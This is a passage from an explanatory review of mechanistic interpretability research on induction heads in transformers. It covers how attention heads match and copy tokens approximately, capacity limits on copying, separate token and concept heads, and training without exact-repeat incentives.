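How well the network retrieves a pattern depends on its separation from the others:

Δᵢ = xᵢ · xᵢ − (the largest xᵢ · xⱼ for any other pattern j)

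If the cue is close enough to pattern i, the network settles within a distance of 2e(N − 1)M · exp(−βΔᵢ) of that pattern, where N is the number of patterns and M is their maximum length. This bound on the error shrinks exponentially as the separation Δᵢ grows. In the invented example, with β equal to 1 and a cue identical to the exact match, the separation is 2 when the near match scores 6, so the near match gets exp(−2), or about 14 per cent, of the exact match's weight. When the near match scores 3, the separation is 5 and it gets about 0.7 per cent.

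Ramsauer and colleagues also describe retrieval when patterns are not well separated. If a few patterns resemble one another but differ from all the rest, the network can settle near the group's average, even when the cue exactly matches one member. If no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of everything it has stored. When an attention head's keys for Marian and Marion form a group of similar patterns, the head returns a mixture of bees and goats but very little about the other people in the prompt.

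Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the network can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors, so storing many items need not cause blending. Random vectors in many dimensions rarely point in similar directions, but the vectors for names that differ by one letter may well be similar. Blending also depends on β multiplied by the separation, so a head with a large enough β could still distinguish similar vectors.

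### How training sets the amount of blurring

Training can adjust this sharpness to suit the data, as D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, found in small transformers. They used artificial sequences with five kinds of token, in which the two latest tokens determine the probabilities for the next one. Their two-layer circuit compares the latest two tokens with every earlier pair and gives each pair a weight proportional to

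exp(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂)

Here m₁ is 1 if the more recent tokens of the two pairs agree and 0 if they don't, and m₂ is defined the same way for the older tokens. When β₁ and β₂ are very large, only exact matches count. With moderate values, pairs that agree on one token also count, and they have the largest weights when the exact pair has not yet occurred. If both values are 2, a full match has a weight of 54.6, a half match 7.4 and a mismatch 1.

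They trained models on two kinds of sequence. In the first, knowing what tends to follow one pair of tokens doesn't help predict what follows any other pair. In the second, pairs that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations, so matching only the last token of a pair still helps predict what comes next. Each sequence could also begin with a special start token, which receives a fixed share of the attention and keeps the model's predictions from being overconfident after only a few observations.

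With the start token, models trained on the first kind of sequence attended only to exact matches and the start token. Models trained on the second kind, where treating similar contexts alike helped prediction, also attended to half matches and gave more weight to those that agreed on the more recent token. Without the start token, models trained on the first kind also used half matches, because they had no other way to avoid overconfidence when exact matches were scarce.

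This theory covers a narrower kind of approximate matching than the conjecture does. D'Angelo and colleagues count how many tokens in two contexts are identical, and their circuit treats any two different tokens as equally different. The theory can explain a match between "Marian Holt" and "Marian Hill", but not one based on the similarity between "Marian" and "Marion".

### Similarity or rules

A model that relies on approximate matching should treat a new item like the earlier items it most resembles. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalization, an exemplar being a single remembered example. A model could instead find a simple rule that explains the examples and apply it. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a test in which these two methods lead to different answers.

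Each item in the test has two features, the first either A or B and the second either X or W. The model sees AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then has to label BX. The first feature alone explains all the labels, so a rule based on it gives BX the same label as BW. Comparing BX with the labeled examples produces a tie, because BX shares one feature with BW and one with AX.

Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial vectors generalized either by rule or by exemplar, depending on where the information was. They followed the rule when training had stored the labels in their weights. When the labelled examples appeared only in the context, they gave the two labels about equally often, as expected from exemplar-based generalization.

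Chan and colleagues then gave the test to language models, with words for shapes and colours as the features and nonsense words as the labels. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, tended to generalize by colour whatever the examples were, so the researchers compared its answers with those it gave to control prompts in which both features were equally predictive. Relative to this baseline, the model more often followed the feature that predicted the label, so it was partly using a rule. A 7-billion-parameter model did this less, and a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly as exemplar-based generalization predicts.

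Training the small transformers on sequences that could only be solved with a rule made them follow rules, but enlarging them did not, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns, and that only larger models pick them up.

These results limit what similarity can explain. If a model compares items by a fixed measure that treats both features alike, the comparison doesn't favor either label for BX. An attention head could still produce the rule-based answer by comparing only the first feature, because its key map can ignore the second. But the model would first have to infer from the examples which feature matters, which a fixed similarity function doesn't do.

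*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini in a game where players see some numbers from a hidden set and judge which others belong to it. After a single number, people extended the set to nearby numbers and to groups such as the multiples of 5, whereas o1-mini mostly stuck to the number it had seen. With two or three examples, o1-mini used both similarity and rules. This is evidence against blurred representations alone driving its judgments, because they should have led it to generalize to nearby numbers after one example.

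### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran a kind of experiment that Olsson and colleagues had not run on large models. They ranked every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by how well it attended to the right token in repeated random text, then replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with average values. One per cent of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads is about ten heads.

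In one task, the models had to label sequences such as X H X H "Foo" and four random letters "Bar". Other tasks used pairs of words. In one, a fruit and an animal were "Foo", and a piece of furniture and a profession were "Bar". In the two-way word tasks, the prompts left out examples that shared a word with the query, so that the models could not rely on exact word matches. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy, in per cent, with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50.

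| Task | All heads working | Without the top 1% | Without the top 3% | Without a random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs, first set | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, second set | 99.4 | 94.9 | 67.2 | 97.7 |

The largest drop from removing 1 per cent of the heads was about 32 points, on the repeated letters. The largest drop for InternLM2-20B was about 18 points. The word pairs test approximate matching more directly, and on them the same ablation lowered Llama-3-8B's score by only 3 to 5 points. With ten examples, the task may be easy enough that the remaining heads suffice. The drop was 11 to 13 points with five examples, and 23 to 25 points in a harder version with four categories and twenty examples.

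In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category as the current one. After a fruit, for example, a head could no longer attend to the animals that had come after earlier fruits. Blocking the top 1 per cent of heads in this way did nearly as much damage as removing them in Llama-3-8B, and often more in InternLM2-20B. They also found that at the end of the word "grape", Llama's highest-ranked head attended to words that had come after other fruits, as the conjecture predicts.

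Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute. One candidate is a group of heads that carry the task vector described earlier, a summary of the task that some researchers call a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups shared few or no heads, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some of the heads that carry the task vector.

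To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2 per cent of task heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing task heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The drops Crosbie and Shutova found may therefore have come partly from heads that do both jobs, although Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models included neither of the models Crosbie and Shutova used.

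The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much prediction error falls over the course of a text. Using that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more than task heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar division in newer designs, including models that run the same layers several times. The conjecture that approximate induction accounts for most in-context learning is therefore more plausible for ordinary text than for prompts made of a few worked examples.

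### Choosing between repeated words

The "Mrs Potter" error shows that an induction head needs more than the current word when different words have followed it before. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, found heads that use this wider context. One of their prompts mentions San Antonio, where the speaker saw the Alamo, and San Francisco, with its Golden Gate Bridge. It ends by saying that seeing the Alamo made the speaker realize how much they liked San …

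In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in an early layer attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while one in a later layer attended more to "Antonio". Saanum and colleagues call the first kind of head static and the second adaptive. They found the same difference across 16 such sentences, each with the two options in both orders.

Saanum and colleagues studied the mechanism with sequences of short chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders, such as b c a and c b a. The token after c is a in the first chunk and b in the second, so a model can't predict it from c alone. Three Qwen2.5 models learned to predict these sequences from context. When the researchers ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse.

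The adaptive heads depend on other heads that collect information about preceding tokens. A probe could predict from the outputs of several of these heads, with more than 90 per cent accuracy, whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one. Saanum and colleagues call them context-matching heads. When they ablated one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the ones from the right type of chunk. Four models from other families or generations showed signs of the same circuit.

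Context can reduce confusion without changing how the model represents the word itself. The two occurrences of "San" are the same token, but the later head can treat them differently because its queries and keys include information about the surrounding text. This works only if the surrounding text differs in a useful way. A mention of the Alamo suggests San Antonio, but if someone asks only what Marion Holt keeps, the spelling of the first name is the only clue that the answer is the goats.

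## 2023: Whether a copying circuit has room for exact copies

An induction circuit can distinguish Marion from Marian only if its vectors keep enough detail. One position must hold both the token A and the token B that followed it, and an attention head must carry B to the end of the prompt. Fabien Roger (2023) argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?*, that the usual account of the circuit leaves out how little room there is for this information.

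GPT-2 Small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 heads per layer, so each head has 64 dimensions. The two-layer model that Roger tested has a stream of 256 dimensions and eight heads of 32 dimensions each. Models like these have vocabularies of roughly 50,000 tokens. Roger concluded that the copying circuit could fit tokens A and B into so few dimensions only with very lossy compression, although the circuit is usually described as working for any A and B.

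### Separate subspaces or subtraction

Roger proposed two schemes for sharing the space. In the first, B occupies only some of the dimensions at its position, and the previous-token head writes a compressed copy of A into the rest. The induction head matches the current token against the compressed A, then copies B.

In this scheme, A can lose a lot of detail without much harm, and Roger noted that the loss even helps with approximate matching. The copy of B has to be much more precise, because it must identify one token out of the whole vocabulary.

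In the second scheme, the previous-token head writes A with its sign reversed, so the position holds B − A. The induction head can still find this position, because the vector contains A and the key map can reverse the sign again. It copies B − A to the end of the prompt, where the stream already holds A, and the two add up to B. If the prompt ends with "doctor" instead of "physician", the sum is B plus the difference between the two words' vectors, which is small if the vectors are similar. The drawback is that A cancels only if both copying steps preserve it almost exactly.

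### The experiment

Roger tested the two-layer model on sequences of the form … A B … A, in which A and B were random tokens and each gap held ten more. For comparison, Roger shuffled every token except the last, so that B almost never came right after A. The measure, called induction strength, is the change in the log odds of B:

S = log[P / (1 − P)] − log[P₀ / (1 − P₀)]

P is the probability of B after the original sequence, and P₀ is its probability after the shuffled one. If P₀ is 0.1 per cent and P is 20 per cent, S is about 5.5.

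Roger measured induction strength for 10,000 tokens, averaging over 256 sequences with each token as A and another 256 with it as B. Strength varied widely between tokens but was fairly high for almost all of them, so the model was not saving space by copying only a small part of its vocabulary. Induction strength varied about as much with the choice of A as with the choice of B. Roger had expected B to matter more under the separate-subspace scheme, which needs an accurate copy only of B. The subtraction scheme fits this result better because it needs accurate copies of both.

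A second result fits neither scheme well. The circuit also made tokens similar to B more likely, with an induction strength roughly halfway between that of B and that of random tokens. Halfway in log odds still leaves a large difference in odds. If the log odds of B rise by 6 and those of a similar token by 3, the odds of B grow about 400-fold and the similar token's about 20-fold. Induction strength fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, but only a little from the nearest neighbour to the fifteenth.

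The spill onto similar tokens could mean that the circuit compresses B, as Roger suggested, but a perfect copy could also produce it. The model scores each token by the dot product of its final vector with that token's output vector. Roger chose the neighbours by the cosine between output vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a head delivered an exact copy of B's output vector, a token with a cosine of 0.5 to B and a vector of the same length would get half the boost. This would also explain the sharp drop after B if B's fifteen nearest neighbours all have similar cosines to it. The spill would show compression inside the head only if it were larger than these cosines predict, and Roger did not make that comparison.

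*Some common confusion about induction heads* (2023) also cautions that heads doing something more complicated in ordinary text may fall back on copying in random text, where almost no other strategy is useful. Earlier tests by Redwood Research had found that, even in the two-layer model, induction heads use many more paths than the simple two-head circuit. A poor fit to two simple schemes is therefore unsurprising.

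### How many tokens fit in 64 dimensions

Identifying one of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 bits, which the signs of 16 numbers can encode. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 numbers, so it has enough raw capacity. But the model reads tokens out with dot products, so the right token must also score clearly higher than every other token.

If each token had a random direction in 64 dimensions, the cosine between two tokens would typically be about 0.125 above or below zero. Among 50,000 other tokens, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.5 with an exact copy of the right token, compared with 1 for the right token itself.

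| Dimensions | Cosine of the closest of 50,000 random competitors |
|---|---|
| 32 (one head in Roger's model) | 0.67 |
| 64 (one head in GPT-2 Small) | 0.50 |
| 128 (two such heads together) | 0.36 |
| 768 (GPT-2 Small's whole stream) | 0.15 |

A softmax can turn this gap into a nearly certain choice if the scores are large enough. In 64 dimensions, multiplying every cosine by 10 gives the right token only about 17 per cent of the probability, because the small probabilities of the 50,000 wrong tokens add up. Multiplying by 15 gives it about 92 per cent, and by 20, 99.8 per cent.

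Errors in the copy matter more. Suppose the copied vector has length 1 and picks up a random error across all 64 dimensions. If the error has length 0.8, the right token still scores highest almost every time. If the error has length 1.6, another token scores higher about a third of the time, and at 2.4 this happens about nine times in ten.

Exact copying through one head is therefore possible in principle. The limit is the size of the margin between the right token and its closest competitor, relative to the noise. Some of that noise is interference, because the head also attends a little to other positions and other features overlap with B in the stream. Real tokens also don't have random directions, so the margin can be small. If two names have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the margin between them is only 0.1.

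The same arithmetic supports Roger's remark about A. To find the right position, the head only has to distinguish A from the other items in the prompt. With 20 other items and 16 dimensions, the closest random competitor has a cosine of about 0.45, a slightly better margin than B has with 64 dimensions. The circuit can therefore compress A much more than B, as long as the prompt doesn't contain another item very similar to A.

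### Matching tokens the circuit has never seen repeated

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, showed how a circuit can learn to match arbitrary tokens without storing a rule for each. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on sequences of 64 tokens, each containing a repeated segment of 10 to 19 tokens. Some tokens were much more common than others. They tested the model on repeated segments of 25 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

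At first the model learned only which tokens were common. Around step 2,000 its errors on the new kind of sequence dropped abruptly. At the same moment, the directions in which the first layer wrote information became nearly the same as the directions from which the second layer read it.

The score between the current token x and an earlier token y depends on two matrices. W_OV describes what the first layer copies from y, and W_QK describes how the second layer compares that copy with x. In the trained model, their product was roughly a multiple λ of the identity matrix plus noise, which gives

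score = xᵀ W_QK W_OV y ≈ λ xᵀy

The circuit therefore compares the two tokens' own vectors and can match a token that was never repeated in training. The formula also gives a high score to any token with a similar vector, so approximate matching needs no separate mechanism.

A later version of *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* looked for the same alignment in full-sized language models. It extracted a small set of directions, called the bridge subspace, that each model's induction heads share. This subspace has 50 dimensions in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the stream's width in the other models. The researchers then edited a quarter of all the attention heads. The model copied repeated text nearly as well as before when these heads could use only the bridge subspace for their comparisons, but its accuracy fell heavily when they could use everything except that subspace. The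 results were similar when the repeat was approximate, with words in lower case the first time and in capitals the second.

This supports one part of Roger's separate-subspace scheme, since 50 dimensions are enough to find the right position, but it doesn't show how the model stores or copies B. Swapping query-key matrices among the induction heads barely affected copying, while replacing them with matrices from other heads did much more damage. If two names overlap in these 50 dimensions, every head that relies on those dimensions will probably have trouble telling the names apart, even if the rest of the stream keeps them distinct.

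### The cost of arbitrary matches

Some useful matches don't follow from similarity. For example, a head that attends from each country to its capital has to store the pairs in its weights. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) calculated how much query and key width a single layer needs to store such pairs and pick the right partner out of any prompt.

Adler's basic design gives every target a random signature, a list of d entries that are each +1 or −1. The target uses its signature as its key, and the item that should attend to it uses the same signature as its query. A matching pair then scores d, while a wrong pair typically scores about √d above or below zero. With 64 dimensions, a matching pair scores 64 and a wrong pair typically scores about 8 or −8. The width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items, so one fairly small head can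 handle a very large vocabulary.

This works if every item has a dimension of its own. When the stream holds items in superposition, a little of each one leaks into the others' scores. The leakage within a head grows with the number of pairs that the head handles. For m pairs and a stream of D dimensions, the total width that Adler's design needs is proportional to

- (m/D)² · log m with one head
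- (m/D) · log m with the pairs divided among m/D heads

For 50,000 pairs and GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, m/D is about 65, so a single head would need about 65 times the total width of many small heads, ignoring constants. Adler notes that a cleverer single-head design might do better. But if a design uses numbers of limited precision or keeps a fixed margin between right and wrong matches, it can't use much less width than the second formula gives. In trained layers with up to 4,096 items, the smallest width that worked followed this formula closely.

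Several heads also outperformed one in a more realistic test, which used GPT-2's vectors for 6,144 common tokens. The prompt listed 16 pairs of tokens and a query. A one-layer transformer had to recall the query's partner from its weights, find that partner in one of the pairs and name the other token in the pair. It came close to perfect accuracy when 512 dimensions were divided among several heads. With a single head of 256 or 512 dimensions, some training runs failed completely and the others stalled at about 81 per cent. The complete failures suggest that a single head is also harder to train, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

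An induction circuit needs much less capacity than a table of arbitrary token pairs, because it has to match every token to itself. One rule covers the whole vocabulary, so the model doesn't have to store 50,000 separate pairs. Matching by similarity uses the same rule and needs almost no extra capacity, whereas each arbitrary pair takes up more. This may be one reason models rely on similarity where they can.

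### Larger models

Several heads can also carry a copy together, which gives it more than 64 dimensions. Anthropic calls such sharing attention superposition, and its *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a toy version in which a model learned to fit five attention patterns into two heads.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer language model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer that represented the layer's computation with 100,000 features, each of which could use any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Many features that performed induction used nearly the same mixture of heads.

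The amount of information copied seemed to form a continuum across features, so a copy may carry a whole token or only some of its properties. Jermyn and colleagues had instead expected that some features might copy a single dimension of information and others large chunks, with little in between. They describe all of these results as preliminary.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later Anthropic tool for inspecting individual heads, shows where the blurring takes place in one induction head of Claude Haiku 3.5. This head works on rhymes. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The researchers broke the attention score down into features and found that the head was matching the vowel sound. It then copied the line break, just as an exact induction head would. All of the approximation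 was in finding the position, which agrees with Roger's point that A can be blurred much more than B. However, this is a single head, and a line break is an easy token to copy.

Another head in the same model helps pick out relevant content, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Its key map turns features that are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream into similar keys, so they become hard to tell apart only when the head reads them.

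A head can even reverse the similarities in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues found one that attends from a country to places that don't belong there. They gave the model 185 sentences that wrongly listed one foreign city among a country's own, and in 98 per cent of them the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The average cosine similarity between countries and their own cities is 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 after the head's query and key maps. The similarity of two items in the residual stream therefore does not reliably predict whether a particular head will confuse them.

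## 2025: Separate circuits for copying words and copying meanings

The rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5 uses a loose match to find the position to copy from, but it copies the exact token. Some other tasks, such as translating "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", require a model to copy a phrase's meaning without its wording.

In April 2025, Sheridan Feucht and three colleagues at Northeastern University reported in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models have two separate sets of attention heads for copying. Token induction heads copy the next token exactly, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

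The name refers to a theory that people can read a word either by sounding it out piece by piece or by recognizing it whole. Some people lose the first ability after a brain injury. One such patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", and so still had access to the words' meanings but not to their letters.

### Finding the two kinds of head

Models often split a word into several tokens. For example, "waxwing", the name of a bird, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers reasoned that a head that copies one token at a time would help the model predict only the next token, while a head that copies the whole word would also help it predict the token after that.

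They tested this by patching, which means recording a component's output on one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another. The procedure for each head was as follows:

1. The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string again followed by "w".
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens replace the first half, so it contains no "waxwing" to copy.
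3. The researchers record the head's output on the clean prompt at the last random token, just before the final "w".
4. They insert this output at the same place in the corrupted prompt and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after "w".

The head's concept copying score is the average rise over 1,024 names and phrases, such as "Paul Chambers". For the token copying score, the researchers replace "waxwing" with random tokens and measure the rise in the probability of the first of them.

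A head with a high concept score might copy several tokens at a time, regardless of their meaning. To check this, the researchers also measured the rise in the probability of the second random token. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for the names and phrases, so the heads seem to copy meaningful units.

Few heads ranked high on both scores. Concept heads were mostly in early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The two kinds also attended to different positions. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its top token heads attended to "window" and its top concept heads to "ane". Earlier research had found that models gather a word's meaning at its last token.

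The division is imperfect. In Llama-2-7B, the token score correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept score correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. The third-ranked token head attended to both tokens.

### Removing each kind of head

The researchers then ablated the top-ranked heads of each kind in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text. Each task had 1,024 prompts. Each prompt listed ten words and then the first nine answers, and the model had to give the tenth. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

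| Task | Example | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | chiens → dogs | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Synonyms | dangerous → hazardous | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | Accuracy drops | Little change |
| Copying English words | stumble → stumble | Little change | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | ence Camer → ence Camer | Little change | Copying fails |

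Each ablation left intact the tasks that the other disrupted, which would be unlikely if both had merely damaged the model in general. Copying English words survived both ablations because either kind of head can do it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports behavioural evidence, not based on ablation, of a split in how models use distant text that is consistent with these two routes.

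The other models separated the two routes less neatly. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation for this but noted that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. The separation in Llama-2-7B was also weaker for words that consist of a single token, where copying the token and copying the word are nearly the same.

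### Paraphrasing instead of copying

To test how removing token heads affects copying a whole sentence, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice and let it continue. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. Without its top 32 token heads, about 3 per cent of all its heads, the model paraphrased it. "In many cases" became "many times", "my poet's fiery orb" became "his fiery orb", and "not without pleasure" disappeared.

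Llama-3-8B did something similar with computer code. The original was a Python loop that collects every second item of a list. With 32 token heads removed, the model correctly rewrote the loop as a list comprehension, which does the same thing in a single line.

Other outputs changed the meaning as well as the wording. In OLMo-2-7B's version of the Nabokov sentence, the narrator rereads the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Llama-2-7B also turned the loop into a list comprehension, but the comprehension does something different from the loop. Pythia-6.9B added that the comments were "in general, true", though it stayed much closer to the original when the researchers removed only 16 heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from.

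The remaining heads didn't always take over the copying. When asked for a third copy of a numbered list of ten English words, Llama-3-8B reproduced the words without the numbers, but OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B produced none of the words.

### What the concept heads carry

To test whether concept heads carry meaning independently of language, the researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from one translation prompt and inserted them into another. The first prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate the Spanish word "niño" (child) into Italian, and the second asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. With the inserted outputs, the model tended to answer the second prompt with the Chinese word for "child", combining the first prompt's meaning with the second's output language. Llama-3-8B and other language combinations gave similar results.

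The heads that carry the task vector, the internal summary of what the prompt asks for, had the opposite effect. Patching them from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model give its original answer in English instead of Russian. These heads overlap somewhat with the concept heads, and in both Llama models the same head ranks highest in both sets. Removing concept heads could therefore also remove some information about the task, but the different effects of patching suggest that the two sets mostly do different things.

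Together with the paraphrases, these results are the most direct causal evidence for the claim. The concept heads carry a meaning that the model can express in several languages, which is a form of generalization. Without the token heads, the model has to rely on the concept heads, and its output keeps much of the meaning but gets the words wrong. The claim predicts this kind of error, whereas most ablation experiments show only that a model gets worse at a task.

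Whether an output is an error depends on the task. "Many times" may be a good paraphrase, but it is wrong when the task is to copy the text exactly.

Ablating the heads that would have copied the exact tokens doesn't erase those tokens from the residual stream. The information about wording is therefore still in the model, but the remaining heads don't use it.

Some of the substitutions may have another cause. Where the narrator writes "comments to" the lines, the damaged Llama-2-7B wrote "comments on", which is more common in English. A model that can't copy a token has to rely on its general knowledge of what usually comes next, and that could produce some of the same changes even if the concept heads' outputs weren't blurred. Measuring how often the new words are close neighbours of the originals in those outputs would help to separate the two explanations, but the published paraphrases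 are individual examples.

The experiments also test only one half of approximate matching. The model can use the numbers in the vocabulary lists to find the right place, so the tests mainly concern what a head copies from there. In the prompt that pairs "physician" with 7 and ends with "doctor", the model must instead find the place by similarity and then copy the number exactly.

### Two routes and the trade-off

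An intact model has both kinds of head, so it is not bound by the trade-off that comes with a single comparison. By the two-item formulas of Nurisso and colleagues, a model that used a blur of 0.1 for items already in the prompt and 0.5 for new items would score 95 per cent on identification and 75 per cent on generalization, and no single blur value can achieve both scores.

The two routes can share one residual stream because they read different parts of it. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this in Llama-2-7B with word analogies. If the vectors for capitals and countries have a regular structure, Athens − Greece + China should land closest to Beijing. With the model's raw vectors, the nearest word was correct 47 per cent of the time. Multiplying each vector by the combined output maps of the top 80 concept heads, which keep the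 information those heads normally copy, raised accuracy to 80 per cent.

The token heads' maps worked better for changes of spelling, such as code to coding. Making nouns plural worked with either set of maps, since it changes both meaning and spelling. Accuracy held up when the researchers kept only 256 of the 4,096 directions in each combined map. Two words can therefore be nearly the same under the concept heads' maps and clearly different under the token heads' maps, even though both sets of maps are applied to the same vectors.

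Two routes help only if the model gives the right one more influence. When it translates "chiens", a token head may promote the French word while a concept head promotes "dogs", and both outputs are added to the same residual stream. The heads that carry the task vector probably help determine which route has more influence, since patching them can change the language of the answer. If they fail, the model could copy a word it should translate, or paraphrase text it should copy.

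Copying exact tokens can also cause errors. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models keep using the right pronoun for a person. Token-level copying tends to repeat the most recent pronoun, which may refer to someone else. Concept heads help the model choose correctly. Ablating 11 of them reduced accuracy to 16 per cent in two OLMo models, and ablating 29 reduced it to 30 per cent in Qwen-7B.

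Similarly, a token head that matches only the word "keeps" could confuse the beekeeper with the goat-keeper. Having two routes therefore eases the trade-off but does not guarantee that either one can distinguish two particular items.

Developers can also give a model a separate component for exact copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added one to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary ones and formed fewer induction heads, 4 instead of 13 to 15 in a test with 128-token sequences. The new component did work that ordinary models spread across many heads. Freeing attention heads from exact copying might leave them more capacity for matching by meaning, but the comparison of induction heads doesn't test that.

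### Training a model with less reason to copy

If concept heads can work without token heads in a finished model, they might also be able to form without token heads during training. This matters for Olsson and colleagues' conjecture that induction heads drive in-context learning in general, because part of their evidence was that exact copying appears suddenly early in training.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a training method they call Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Hapax leaves out of the training loss any token that completes a repeat of an earlier pair of tokens in the passage, which came to 31.7 per cent of the training data. For example, if "Vera Quill" appears twice, an induction circuit could predict the second "Quill" from the first, so that prediction doesn't count towards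 the loss, though the model still reads the word.

They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text, one in the ordinary way and one with Hapax. By the end, the Hapax model was 66 per cent less accurate on repeated random tokens than the ordinary model. A control run showed that this wasn't just the result of training on fewer tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model copied with 93.7 per cent accuracy, a model that skipped as many tokens as Hapax but at random copied with 93.5 per cent, and the Hapax model copied with 13.3 per cent.

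The researchers then gave both models tasks with five examples in the prompt. The first two tasks in the table are extractive, meaning the model has to pick the answer out of the question. The others are abstractive, meaning the model has to produce an answer that the question doesn't contain. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
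| Find a person's name in a text | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Put a verb into the past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Translate from Spanish to English | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Give a synonym | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Judge the sentiment of a text | 64.6 | 17.4 |

Hapax did much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks, and was significantly better on only one of them. On the 34 abstractive tasks, it did almost as well on average, scoring 19.5 per cent compared with 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model. Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a significant difference.

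Sentiment is an exception that reveals a weakness in the test. Sentiment questions have only a few possible labels, and the right one often appears in the examples, so a model can score well by copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests without any examples that shared the correct answer. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1 per cent, while the Hapax model's rose to 22.1 per cent. Hapax did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two differed significantly. But this version puts a model that copies at a disadvantage, because in a task with two labels, all five examples now carry the one that is wrong for the question. The result is stronger evidence that the ordinary model relied partly on copying labels than that Hapax is a better way to learn.

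The models also differed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the fall in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. This fall grew suddenly early in ordinary training but shrank as Hapax training went on, even while performance on abstractive tasks improved. When the researchers counted only tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying, the sudden growth disappeared from the ordinary model and the two models scored about the same. The sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

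Under Hapax, only one of the 128 heads ever attended strongly to the token that followed an earlier copy, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Concept heads and heads that carry task vectors formed about as strongly as in the ordinary model. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads started out as token heads, but the Hapax results suggest that concept heads can develop without a strong set of token heads.

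At least on these tasks, then, models can develop abstractive in-context learning without first becoming good at exact copying. This weakens the link between in-context learning in general and the early jump in copying. The conjecture that large models match items approximately remains open, because Hapax discourages only exact repeats.

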